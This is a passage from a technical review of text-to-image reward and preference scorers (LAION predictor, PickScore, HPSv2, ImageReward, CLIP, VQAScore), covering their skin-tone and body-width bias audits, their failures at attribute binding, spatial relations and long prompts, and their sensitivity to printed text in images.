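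On synthetic faces, the LAION predictor's scores rose as the skin got darker, with an asymmetry of −0.211 and a fidelity index of −0.005, indistinguishable from zero. On real faces, the curve was an upside-down U. The fidelity index was +0.074, and the asymmetry was +0.032 (95 per cent confidence interval +0.005 to +0.059), a slight lean towards lighter skin. Anyone who tested only synthetic faces would have reported a clear preference for dark skin. Taylor and colleagues' caption counts seem to point the same way, so someone could easily have taken the two results as confirming each other.

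Xu attributes the synthetic result to the generator, which changes the lighting and composition when it draws people with different skin tones. That could well explain a difference between images. It is a less convincing explanation for the asymmetry, because each comparison is between versions of the same generated face, which all keep the original lighting and composition. The generated faces may differ from photographs before any editing. If many of them were overlit, for instance, darkening the skin would improve them. Xu's data show that the synthetic result does not carry over to photographs, but I consider the reason an open question.

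The other three scorers behave differently from the LAION predictor and from one another. In the table, "n.s." marks results that Xu could not distinguish from zero. The last two columns give the shift in skin tone, in degrees, under best-of-n selection. Negative values mean a shift toward darker skin.

| Scorer | Fidelity index, real faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Fidelity index, placebo outside the skin | Best-of-n shift, synthetic faces | Best-of-n shift, real faces |
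|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | +0.074 | +0.032 | +0.060 | −26.1° | +0.2° (n.s.) |
| PickScore | +0.088 | −0.008 (n.s.) | +0.108 | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | +0.012 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | +0.010 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | +0.0022 | −0.0020 | −14.3° | +4.3° |

Xu calls HPSv2 practically insensitive to skin lightness because its fidelity index is about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's, but that ratio depends on the scorers' scales. When Mannering and colleagues generated 5,000 faces from one prompt with PixArt-α, the HPSv2.1 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.009. The size of Xu's numbers suggests that HPSv2 was left on a similar scale. If so, its asymmetry of 0.0022 is about a quarter of that standard deviation, which is small but not negligible.

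### The placebo outside the skin

An upside-down U in a scorer's ratings of edited real faces could mean that it penalises changes to skin, or that it penalises editing in general. Xu's placebo edit separates the two by applying the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. On a test photograph, the skin barely changed while the rest of the picture did, so the mask worked.

The LAION predictor's penalty for the placebo, an edit to the background, was 0.81 times its penalty for the skin edit (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, the ratio was 1.22 (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals include 1, so neither scorer clearly penalises one edit more than the other. Xu concludes that both scorers have a "fidelity preference", meaning that they favour the unaltered image.

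The intervals are wide, though, and are consistent with a placebo penalty little more than half the skin penalty for the LAION predictor. Lightening the skin and darkening the background also both make a person stand out from the surroundings in a way that the original lighting does not explain. A scorer that penalises mismatched lighting would penalise both edits equally, even if it did not penalise departures from the original in general. Xu's further placebos, which rotated the hue or blurred the whole image, gave mixed evidence on this question, since only the LAION predictor penalised every kind of edit.

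### A random baseline for best-of-n

Because best-of-n picks can inherit a skew from the pool of candidates, Xu compares them with random picks from the same pool:

shift = average skin tone of the top-scoring picks − average skin tone of random picks

Skin tone here is measured by the individual typology angle, a measure from dermatology that is higher for lighter skin. In Xu's test on the known edits, the angle rose by about 2.05 degrees per unit of lightness on photographs and 3.35 on synthetic faces. The LAION predictor's shift of −26.1 degrees on synthetic faces corresponds to skin about eight units darker, which is large given that the edits changed lightness by at most 15 units. On real faces, its shift was +0.2 degrees, with an interval from −2.3 to +2.6. HPSv2's shift of +4.3 degrees on real faces corresponds to skin about two units lighter.

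Results on synthetic faces do not reliably predict results on real ones, though most do not clearly reverse. Across four scorers and three measures, only four of the twelve comparisons reversed with both results significant, and three of those were HPSv2's. HPSv2 is the only scorer whose selections moved significantly in opposite directions on the two kinds of face. PickScore's effects on synthetic faces mostly shrank on real ones.

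Xu also checked whether the penalty for editing differs between FairFace's seven population groups. Seven groups make 21 pairs, and about one of them will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. For the LAION predictor, the largest gap, between East Asian and Indian faces, had a p-value of 0.014 when tested on its own. Xu then shuffled the group labels many times to see how large the biggest gap gets by chance, and by that test the gap was no longer significant. Only HPSv2's group differences remained significant after this test and a correction for running it eight times. With 30 photographs per group, Xu could have missed moderate differences in the other scorers.

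### Why the body-width test failed

The same procedure did not work for body width. Xu generated 54 images of people with a range of builds, then stretched or squeezed each torso to between 0.80 and 1.20 times its original width. The LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward all scored the original highest, and their scores fell as the torso was stretched or squeezed further. This could be misread as a preference for whatever build a person already has.

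But widening or narrowing a torso also distorts the picture, and larger changes distort it more. Within each image, scores correlated at −0.396 with the amount of distortion and +0.004 with measured body width. In a regression that controlled for distortion, only PickScore still showed a significant effect of width.

The width measure was also faulty. It barely responded to the stretching (R² of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so its near-zero correlation with the scores cannot show that the scorers ignore build. Xu therefore draws no conclusion about body bias from this test.

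A pilot with real people had a problem with confounds. Xu used 311 photographs of 62 athletes and described each athlete's build with a number from a 3D body model. PickScore's and ImageReward's effects looked significant when each photograph was treated as independent, but most athletes appear several times, and the effects disappeared when Xu averaged by athlete. The LAION predictor and HPSv2 still showed an association with build. After Xu controlled for height, sex and sport, the LAION predictor's coefficient fell from −0.067 to −0.024 and HPSv2's from −0.0012 to −0.0009, and neither was significant. Much of the LAION predictor's association seems to come from those other differences, since weightlifters are built differently from other athletes and photographed in different places. HPSv2's coefficient fell by only a quarter, so it may not be significant simply because the sample is too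 small.

From the contrast between skin and body, Xu draws three conditions for a valid pixel-level audit:

1. One can change the attribute without changing the composition, pose or background.
2. The edit is reversible and leaves few artefacts of its own.
3. A continuous measure of the attribute exists, and it follows the edit reliably.

Skin lightness meets all three conditions, but body width meets none, so in Xu's terms the torso experiment tests how scorers respond to distortion and does not measure bias. A researcher can check the conditions before collecting any scores. Age and hairstyle would probably fail the second, so most of the attributes people worry about would need generative edits or matched sets.

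### How far the audit reaches

Xu's audit is a single-author preprint. A script checks every reported number against the released results, which guards against copying errors but not faults in the study's design. All the images had a neutral prompt, so the results do not cover prompts that name an occupation or a character trait, where other studies find the largest differences between groups.

Only two of the four scorers, the LAION predictor and PickScore, clearly show the fidelity preference. The confidence interval for ImageReward's index on the skin edit just includes zero, and HPSv2 scored the edited faces slightly higher. The paper's title is broader than these results support.

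The largest limit comes from the first of the three conditions. To keep everything else constant, Xu changed only skin lightness, leaving facial structure and hair as they were, so the edits do not turn a picture of a person of one race into a picture of a person of another. HPS and ImageReward, which ranked White people highest in Abdel Magid and colleagues' matched sets, are also the two scorers for which Xu found no clear penalty for lightness edits. Both findings can be true, because the scorers may respond to features other than skin lightness, or the matched sets may contain differences in lighting and styling that raise the scores of White faces. Xu accepts that the audit has no bearing on rankings of racial groups obtained by other means. Deciding between the two explanations would require placebo edits to the matched sets that change the earrings or the background but not the person.

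## Word order, relations and length in the prompt

CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2 each turn the prompt into one vector and compare it with the picture's vector. This works fairly well for checking whether the things in the prompt appear in the picture. But a prompt can also specify which colour goes with which object, which object is to the left of another, and how many of each there should be. CLIP is bad at matching properties to objects, which researchers call binding. It mostly treats a prompt as an unordered set of words, or "bag of words", so a prompt with its adjectives swapped scores about the same as the original.

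### Why a list of words is enough

CLIP learned from batches of image–caption pairs. For image i in a batch, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j))]

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, multiplied by a scaling constant, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The loss becomes small once an image's own caption scores well above the others.

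Suppose CLIP is trained on an image of an orange square and a blue triangle. With invented numbers, the caption "an orange square and a blue triangle" scores 30, and a thousand other captions in the batch, about dogs, kitchens and beaches, score 15 each. The loss for the image is about 0.0003, and a text network that only recorded which words occur could do just as well. If the batch also contains "a blue square and an orange triangle", such a network gives it 30 too, because the words are the same. Each of the two captions then gets a probability of one half, and the loss rises to ln 2, or 0.69. Training pushes CLIP to match colours to shapes only when a batch contains captions like these two, and a random batch of web captions almost never does.

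Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) give much the same explanation in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. They also had CLIP choose between the true caption and the swapped one for computer-rendered scenes with two objects, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. CLIP was right 56 per cent of the time on coloured shapes from the CLEVR dataset, and 51 and 50 per cent on two sets of animal scenes.

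### Tests built on swapped captions

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2022 with ARO, a benchmark that tests whether a model scores the true caption of a real photograph above one with its attributes swapped, its relation reversed or its words shuffled. Koishigarina and colleagues report that a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) got 63 per cent on both attributes and relations. It got 48 per cent on shuffled captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, though there the true caption had to outscore several shuffled versions at once.

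Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground in 2022. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) describes its 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions that share many of their words. A model earns a caption point for picking the right caption for both pictures, a picture point for picking the right picture for both captions, and a group point for doing both. Guessing earns the caption point and the picture point a quarter of the time each. It earns the group point one time in six, because both true pairs must outscore both false ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores. Some items also require non-literal reasoning or an understanding of symbolic pictures such as children's drawings, so a low Winoground score does not come from word order alone.

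A language model could reject many altered captions, such as "a table on a bowl" in place of "a bowl on a table", without seeing the picture. Hsieh and colleagues called such benchmarks "hackable" and in 2023 released SugarCrepe, whose false captions are fluent and make sense. Each is made by adding an object or attribute, replacing one, or swapping two. Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP scores 73 per cent on additions, 80 on replacements and 62 on swaps. A model can usually catch an added or replaced word by checking whether each word matches something in the picture, but this doesn't work for swaps because the true and false captions contain the same words.

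The criticism also casts some doubt on the first remedy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained CLIP as NegCLIP, adding captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives to every batch. The score rose from 48 to 86 per cent on shuffled COCO captions, but only from 62 to 75 per cent on SugarCrepe's swaps. Part of the larger gain may come from learning to recognise shuffled sentences.

### Where the binding gets lost

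A model could fail these tests because its vectors contain no information about binding, or because they contain it but the cosine similarity does not reflect it. Koishigarina and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on CLIP's vectors while CLIP stays fixed. For each type of object, they trained one probe on image vectors and another on text vectors. Given the vector for a scene with a red cube and a blue cylinder, the probe for cubes should output "red". Each combination of object and attribute appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the probes could not succeed by memorising combinations.

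On the three rendered datasets, the image probes were right 96, 99 and 95 per cent of the time, and the text probes 99 or 100 per cent. Koishigarina and colleagues compare this with about 12 per cent for random guessing among eight attributes (25 per cent on the dataset with four). I think that baseline is too easy to beat, because a vector that recorded only which two colours were present would let a probe guess right about half the time. A more useful comparison is with encoders they trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those were right 66 per cent of the time for images and 85 per cent for text. The gap to CLIP is wide for images but fairly narrow for text, and a text network may keep some binding information even when its training doesn't require it.

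As the number of objects in the scene grew, the text probes' accuracy stayed above 80 per cent, while the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 60. A further experiment used pictures full of green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so it barely changes a list of the picture's features. A classifier on CLIP's image vectors still found it more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture. Matching the same pictures to captions gave results no better than chance.

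Two vectors can both contain the binding even though their cosine does not depend on it. In a toy example, each vector has six numbers, and the first four register orange, blue, square and triangle. The image network records the binding in the fifth number, as +1 if the square is orange and −1 if it is blue. The text network records it in the sixth.

| | Vector | Cosine with the picture |
|---|---|---|
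| Picture of an orange square and a blue triangle | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | |
| "an orange square and a blue triangle" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
| "a blue square and an orange triangle" | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 |

If a matrix moves the sixth number of each caption into fifth place, the true caption's cosine rises to 1.0 and the swapped caption's falls to 0.6.

Koishigarina and colleagues' repair, LABCLIP, learns a matrix A of this kind and scores a pair as

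score = f_image(x) · A f_text(p)

where f_image and f_text are CLIP's frozen networks. They start with an A that changes nothing and train it on batches that contain a swapped version of every caption. On held-out scenes, accuracy rose from 58 to 95 per cent on CLEVR, and from 53 to 97 and 50 to 94 on the animal scenes. Retraining all of CLIP's 428 million parameters gave 100 per cent, but A has only about 590,000. The weights of the image and text probes also became much more alike, with their cosine on CLEVR going from 0.20 to 0.75.

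The gains on photographs are smaller. With A trained on COCO, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent on ARO's attributes, from 63 to 82 on its relations and from 62 to 74 on SugarCrepe's swaps. With A trained on CC3M, whose web captions resemble the benchmarks less, accuracy on the swaps reached only 68 per cent. LABCLIP is also slightly worse than CLIP at naming single objects, and it beat CLIP on spatial relations only after training on added spatial data. The evidence that CLIP's vectors contain the binding is therefore strong for rendered scenes with a few objects. For photographs, a single matrix recovers only part of the binding, and the rest may be missing from the vectors or stored in a form that a linear map can't recover.

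### Which scorers inherit the weakness

Like CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 compare two separate vectors. Preference training could in principle repair the alignment, since people often reject a picture with the colours the wrong way round. Su, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) by checking how often each scorer rated a true caption above a false one for the same picture. In the table, CV-Bench and WhatsUp are benchmarks of visual understanding that they converted to this format, and CountBench tests counting up to ten. Scores are the percentage correct, and guessing gives 50.

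| Scorer | Winoground | SugarCrepe swaps | Position (CV-Bench) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.4 | 71.9 | 53.5 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| PickScore | 54.6 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| ImageReward | 56.8 | 83.9 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| HPSv3 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
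| VQAScore | 72.9 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 83.4 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

PickScore and HPSv2 inherit this weakness. They score close to chance on Winoground and on position, and they do worse than CLIP on swaps. ImageReward, which uses cross-attention instead of separate image and text vectors, handles swaps much better but still does no better than chance on position.

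HPSv3, with its much larger backbone, is far better at position but no better than CLIP at swaps. Su and colleagues attribute its errors to preference training. They scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B by the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the picture is a good image of the caption, and HPSv3 did worse than this on every test except CountBench, including by about 24 points on swaps. However, Ma and colleagues say they built HPSv3 on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so this may not be a strict comparison of the same model before and after preference training. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model.

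Su and colleagues' own training runs avoid this problem. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's preference data. Its accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 55.3 to 66.3 per cent, but its average over all the caption tests fell from 85.4 to 78.4 per cent, with WhatsUp down 18 points. Updating fewer layers or parameters prevented only a little of the loss on the caption tests, and averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models did not help.

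Their explanation starts by splitting a score into two parts:

s(x, p) = a(x) + m(x, p)

where a(x) is the picture's average score over all prompts and m(x, p) is what depends on the match. An ordinary preference pair has two pictures, so training can reduce the loss by changing a(x) and leaving m(x, p) alone. If the pair is instead one picture with a true and a false caption, a(x) cancels and only the match can reduce the loss. Su and colleagues converted existing question-answering data into 37,444 pairs of this kind and mixed them with about 120,000 ordinary ones. The caption average recovered to 85.3 per cent with no loss of preference accuracy, though accuracy on CV-Bench's position questions fell from 78.9 to 74.5.

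The improvement modestly changed which pictures the scorer selected. Su and colleagues generated 50 pictures per prompt with SD-Turbo, a fast image generator, and kept the highest-scoring one. On GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, colours, positions and counts, 64.5 per cent of their scorer's picks were correct, against 62.4 per cent for the next best scorer. A better scorer cannot help when none of the 50 pictures is correct.

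### Two pictures for one prompt

Scoring different captions against the same picture removes differences in beauty, but it is a slightly unfair test of a preference-trained scorer. The pairwise loss allows each prompt its own score offset, so PickScore might score one caption higher than another for reasons unrelated to the picture and still rank pictures correctly for each caption.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, ran the complementary test, in which a scorer compares two pictures against one prompt. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations and then changed one to three of them. The same generator drew a picture from each version, people checked the results, and the scorer had to rate the picture from the original prompt higher. On 365 pairs, HPSv2.1 was right 46.3 per cent of the time, ImageReward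 47.9 and PickScore 50.9. With this many pairs, anything between about 45 and 55 per cent is compatible with guessing. VQAScore got 60.3 per cent and HPSv3 65.2. Both pictures are scored against the same wording, so wording offsets can't be the main reason that the older scorers fail on position.

HPSv3 and VQAScore did much worse here than on WhatsUp, where both got about 85 per cent. WhatsUp's captions are short and describe, for example, one object above another, while Tang and colleagues' prompts contain several relations, most of which are correct in both pictures. VQAScore's accuracy was 56.7 per cent when one relation changed and 63.8 per cent when two or three did. Large general models did better on the same pairs, with GPT-5 at 89.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 95.1, so the task is reasonable. Tang and colleagues consider those two models too expensive to score every image during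 training.

### What asking a question fixes

VQAScore turns the prompt into a yes-or-no question for a vision-language model instead of comparing two separate vectors. In Su and colleagues' tests, VQAScore, which has no preference training, does much better than CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 on Winoground, swaps and position. It is worse than ImageReward at predicting what people choose, scoring 56.8 per cent against 65.1 per cent on ImageReward's test set.

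Counting remains a weak point. VQAScore got 66.0 per cent on CountBench, well below CLIP's 82.6. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) tested several general vision-language models on counting 10 to 20 objects in synthetic pictures. On flat scenes, GPT-4o was exactly right 12.0 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 5.8 per cent. Counting is harder than answering yes or no about a stated number, and prompts rarely ask for that many objects, but a scorer that queries such a model probably won't be reliable on large counts.

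### Ratings of real generator output

The scorers appear to do better on pictures that generators produce than on swapped captions and planted errors, which are deliberately hard tests. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared scores with human ratings of pictures generated from T2I-CompBench++ benchmark prompts. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical order. "Complex" prompts combine several kinds of requirement, and HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2.

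| Scorer | Colour | Position (2D) | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

ImageReward's 0.39 on position seems inconsistent with its chance-level results on planted errors. The likely reason is that the pictures came from older systems, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which often leave out an object. People give a picture of a dog with no chair a low rating for "a dog to the left of a chair", and a bag-of-words scorer also detects that the chair is missing. Consistent with this, *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that ImageReward and PickScore generally agreed with human judgement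 better than plain CLIP did on prompts that named two objects, or one object and a number. If newer generators omit fewer objects, a larger share of their remaining errors will be ones that these scorers miss.

The scorers differ most clearly on colour. VQAScore and ImageReward do well, while CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS, which all compare two vectors, stay below 0.3. Their low results would be expected if they can detect red and blue in a picture but not which object is which colour.

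### Long prompts

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens. In practice, software cuts off anything beyond that, so the extra words have no effect on the score. PickScore and HPSv2 have the same limit because they are built on CLIP.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) measured the effect of CLIP's cut-off on 22,000 pairs of captions averaging 150 words. Both captions in a pair described the same image, but one had an error introduced into it. In 43 per cent of pairs, the error came after the cut-off and CLIP's score did not change. Across all pairs, the error lowered the median cosine only from 0.303 to 0.294. These scorers therefore don't penalize a generator for leaving out a red scarf mentioned in the last sentence of a long prompt.

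Words can lose influence well before the cut-off. In *Long-CLIP* (2024), CLIP's success rate at finding the picture that matched a long caption rose only slowly once the caption passed 20 tokens. The later words did contain useful information, because the paper's own model, built for long text, kept improving as captions grew. *SPECS* (2025) found that CLIPScore agreed reasonably well with human ratings for captions below 60 tokens, and recommends its own measure for longer ones.

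There appears to be no published test of how prompt length alone changes the score that PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward gives a fixed picture. *High Fidelity Text to Image Generation with Contrastive Alignment and Structural Guidance* (2025) comes closest. In its results, CLIP score rises as prompts grow from 5 to 20 words and falls for longer ones, but each prompt length had newly generated pictures, so the curve reflects both the scorer's response to length and the generator's. A test of length alone would keep the picture fixed, add true details to its prompt one at a time, and record the change in score. It would also need to repeat this with the details in a different order, since a detail near the start of a prompt may count for more than the same detail near the end.

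HPSv3 and VQAScore use language models that accept prompts much longer than the 77-token limit. Their results on Tang and colleagues' multi-relation prompts suggest that they still don't account for every relation in a prompt.

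## Text that appears inside the image

A scorer that treats the prompt as a bag of words mostly checks whether each word matches something in the picture, and printed text can supply that match. CLIP learned to match printed text from web captions, which often repeat the words in the images they describe. A picture that contains the word "dog" can therefore score as if it showed the animal when the prompt is "a dog".

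### Why contrastive training rewards reading

LAION-2B, a web dataset of about two billion image–caption pairs, includes a picture of a mug printed with "Best Sheep Trainer Alive" and captioned "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". During training, CLIP has to match the picture to this caption among thousands of others in the batch. An image network that recognises only a glass mug can only narrow the choice to captions about mugs. One that also recognises the printed letters can find the right caption easily, because probably no other caption in the batch mentions a sheep trainer. Recognising the letters lowers the loss, so training strengthens the parts of the network that do it.

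An image of the printed word "sheep" and a photograph of a sheep both have vectors close to the text vector for "sheep". The cosine measures only this closeness, so it does not show whether the image contains the animal or the word.

Researchers noticed the effect before anyone traced it to captions. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod. They also found single neurons in CLIP that responded both to a thing and to its written name. Lemesle and colleagues showed that printed words can dominate CLIP's image recognition. In 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a projection of CLIP's vectors that isolates its response to written words from its response to what the image shows.

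### How often captions repeat the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the source in LAION-2B. They ran DeepSolo, a model that finds and transcribes text in images, on the whole dataset, and compared the transcribed words with each caption:

repeated share = (caption words also found in the image) / (all caption words)

Four of the seven words in the mug's caption appear on the mug, so its share is 0.57. Lin and colleagues call any caption with a share above zero a parrot caption.

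DeepSolo detected text in 54.6 per cent of the images. In 61 per cent of those, or a third of the whole dataset, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. One shared word is enough to make a parrot caption, even if that word is "the". Across all the images, 15 per cent of caption words also appeared in the image. Counting near matches raises this to 30 per cent, which allows for transcription errors but may include some false matches. DeepSolo performed poorly on images containing more than 100 words, but these were only about 2 per cent of the data.

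LAION includes only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's original CLIP scored at 0.28 or higher. If CLIP already favoured printed words, this filter would have favoured parrot captions too. Lin and colleagues ran the same count on CC12M, a set of web images collected by rules and without a CLIP filter. In CC12M, 37 per cent of images contained text and 6 per cent of caption words also appeared in the image. The difference from LAION is consistent with the filter concentrating parrot captions, although CC12M's rules for choosing captions also differ in other ways.

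### What happens when the text is removed

Lin and colleagues measured how text in an image affects its score by painting over the text, filling each area from the surrounding pixels, and scoring the edited image against its original caption. As a control, they made the same edit at text positions taken from other images. The scores are average cosine similarities from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP.

| Image | Average similarity to its caption |
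|---|---|
| No text found | 0.3223 |
| Text found, image unaltered | 0.3358 |
| All text painted over | 0.2974 |
| Placebo for all text | 0.3260 |
| Only the words repeated in the caption painted over | 0.2993 |
| Placebo for the repeated words | 0.3341 |

Painting over the repeated words lowered the average score by 0.0365, compared with 0.0017 for the placebo. About 0.035 of the drop therefore comes from removing the words, which is nearly half the gap between the best and worst generators in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

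With their text removed, these images also scored about 0.025 lower than images that never had text. Some of them probably passed LAION's threshold only because of the printed words, and the rest of the picture matched the caption less well.

The effect does not hold for every image. Some scored higher after the text was removed, and Lin and colleagues give the examples of a name on a bag and a watermark, neither closely related to the caption. Large text did not usually raise the score, and small text could still dominate it.

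Lin and colleagues also drew single words on blank backgrounds, in four combinations of black, white and grey, and scored each image against the word it displayed. The average score was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open replication trained on LAION-2B. These scores are about as high as those of LAION photographs without text against their captions, though the comparison is rough because a caption has more words to match. Longer words scored higher, but the scores for two-word phrases fell once the phrases became very long, which they interpret as a sign that CLIP reads word by word.

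### Training on more or less of it

These results show that the released models respond to text, but not where that response came from. Lin and colleagues therefore trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B chosen for the text in their images, keeping the other settings the same. The table shows how accurately a small model (ResNet-50) trained on three million pairs sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes by subject. Guessing would give 0.1 per cent.

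| Training subset | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20.4 |
| No image contains text | 22.8 |
| Every image contains text | 7.1 |
| Every image contains text, but no caption repeats it | 19.3 |
| Every word of every caption appears in the image | 1.2 |
| Removing the text lowers the CLIP score by at least 0.3 | 0.9 |

Text in the images did harm mainly when the captions repeated it, because a model could then succeed in training by reading the text without learning what objects look like. The pattern held for a different architecture and for subsets of 12 million pairs. Models trained only on images with text were also better at matching words printed on blank cards to their captions than models trained on random pairs or on images without text.

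The last row is a problem for anyone who uses CLIP scores to choose training data. Its pairs had the highest average CLIP score, 0.376, of the subsets Lin and colleagues built by this criterion, but they produced the worst model. Pairs that scored higher after their text was removed averaged only 0.319, and the model trained on them reached 18.1 per cent.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with BLIP, the model that ImageReward builds on. Training only on images that contained text, rather than on random pairs, raised BLIP's success at finding the right picture for a caption from 56.3 to 70.1 per cent on TextCaps, where reading matters. It lowered success from 48.9 to 42.9 per cent on COCO, whose captions describe everyday scenes and only require recognising what the picture shows.

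Training on images without text reduces this bias considerably. Lin and colleagues removed every LAION image in which they detected text, applied some quality filters, and trained a CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs. Its average similarity on the blank cards was 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's model. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6 per cent, against 63.3 per cent for OpenAI's model, which was trained on about four times as many pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from removing the text.

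### Do preference-trained scorers keep the habit?

PickScore and HPSv2 share an OpenCLIP backbone, according to *ReNO* (2024), a paper on noise optimization. The OpenCLIP family responded more strongly to printed words in Lin and colleagues' tests. But those tests used the smaller ViT-B/32 versions, and preference training could have changed how strongly the backbone responds.

Preference training might have left most of CLIP's response to printed text in place. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a picture of the word "dog" will presumably choose the other image, and training on that choice would lower the score of the printed word. But the generators behind Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 were poor at drawing legible words, so people rarely had the chance to reject such an image.

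There appears to be no published test of how PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 or HPSv3 responds when only the printed words in a picture change. Such a test would be cheap. One would take photographs of dogs, add a small panel to each, and score them for "a photo of a dog" with the panel blank, with "dog" on it, and with an unrelated word of the same length, such as "cup". The measure is

reading effect = E[s(x with "dog", p) − s(x with "cup", p)]

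Suppose, with invented numbers, that PickScore gives the plain photograph 20.5, the blank panel 20.2, "cup" 20.1 and "dog" 20.6. The panel lowers the score by 0.3 and lettering lowers it by another 0.1, but changing "cup" to the matching word, "dog", raises it by 0.5. Comparing only the "dog" and plain versions would show a gain of 0.1 and miss most of the matching word's effect.

Adding the same panels to photographs of cats would show whether a cat labelled "dog" can outscore an unlabelled dog. Some people may like a labelled picture, so collecting people's votes on the same pairs would show whether the score departs from their judgement. Finally, the test should also use the prompt "a dog next to a sign that says 'dog'", where a good scorer should reward the word because it belongs in the picture. A scorer that gives the word the same bonus under both prompts is responding to a match between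 words rather than to the request.

The closest existing evidence comes from training a generator. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, report that some reward models can encourage unrequested, garbled text. They trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score combined with checklists answered by a vision-language model. Garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring patterns in 205 failures of their best early version. In one example, the generator covered a napkin in meaningless strings, although the prompt asked for no text.

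This does not show which scorer is responsible. Ban and colleagues used both PickScore and a new scorer trained on about five million votes, and the checklists may have contributed too. FLUX.2 may also tend to add text by itself. The official instructions for expanding its prompts say that it produces gibberish on signs and labels unless the prompt supplies the words, and they tell the language model doing the expansion to supply them. Ban and colleagues expanded their evaluation prompts this way, so some of the unrequested text may have come from the expanded prompts.

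Their remedy gives slightly better evidence. Whenever a detector found garbled or needlessly repeated text in an image, they set any positive preference score to zero and left negative scores alone. Among the new model's wins against the original FLUX.2, the share due to clean text rose from 3 to 9 per cent. We would expect this if the preference score rewarded images with garbled text, or at least didn't penalise them enough. The overall win rate barely changed, from 64.2 to 63.5 per cent.

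### Scoring the words the prompt asked for

When a prompt asks for a shop sign that says "FRESH BREAD", a score should rise if those words appear. Most scorers for this task use optical character recognition (OCR), software that transcribes text from an image, and compare the transcription with the request. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TextPecker*, give the usual rule as

S = 1 − Nₑ / Nₜ

where Nₜ is the length of the requested text and Nₑ is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The rule gives no credit for matching the prompt's other words, so a sign saying "bakery" earns nothing just because the prompt mentions one.

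Scorers differ on what to do with extra words. When Ban and colleagues trained a second generator, Ideogram-4, they found that training could substantially degrade its text, and added a score for each requested phrase:

0.5 × exact + 0.3 × partial + 0.2 × recall

"Exact" is 1 if the requested phrase appears word for word, "partial" is a fuzzy similarity, and "recall" is the share of the phrase's words found anywhere in the image. Prompts that request no text are left out, so unrequested words in those images don't affect the score.

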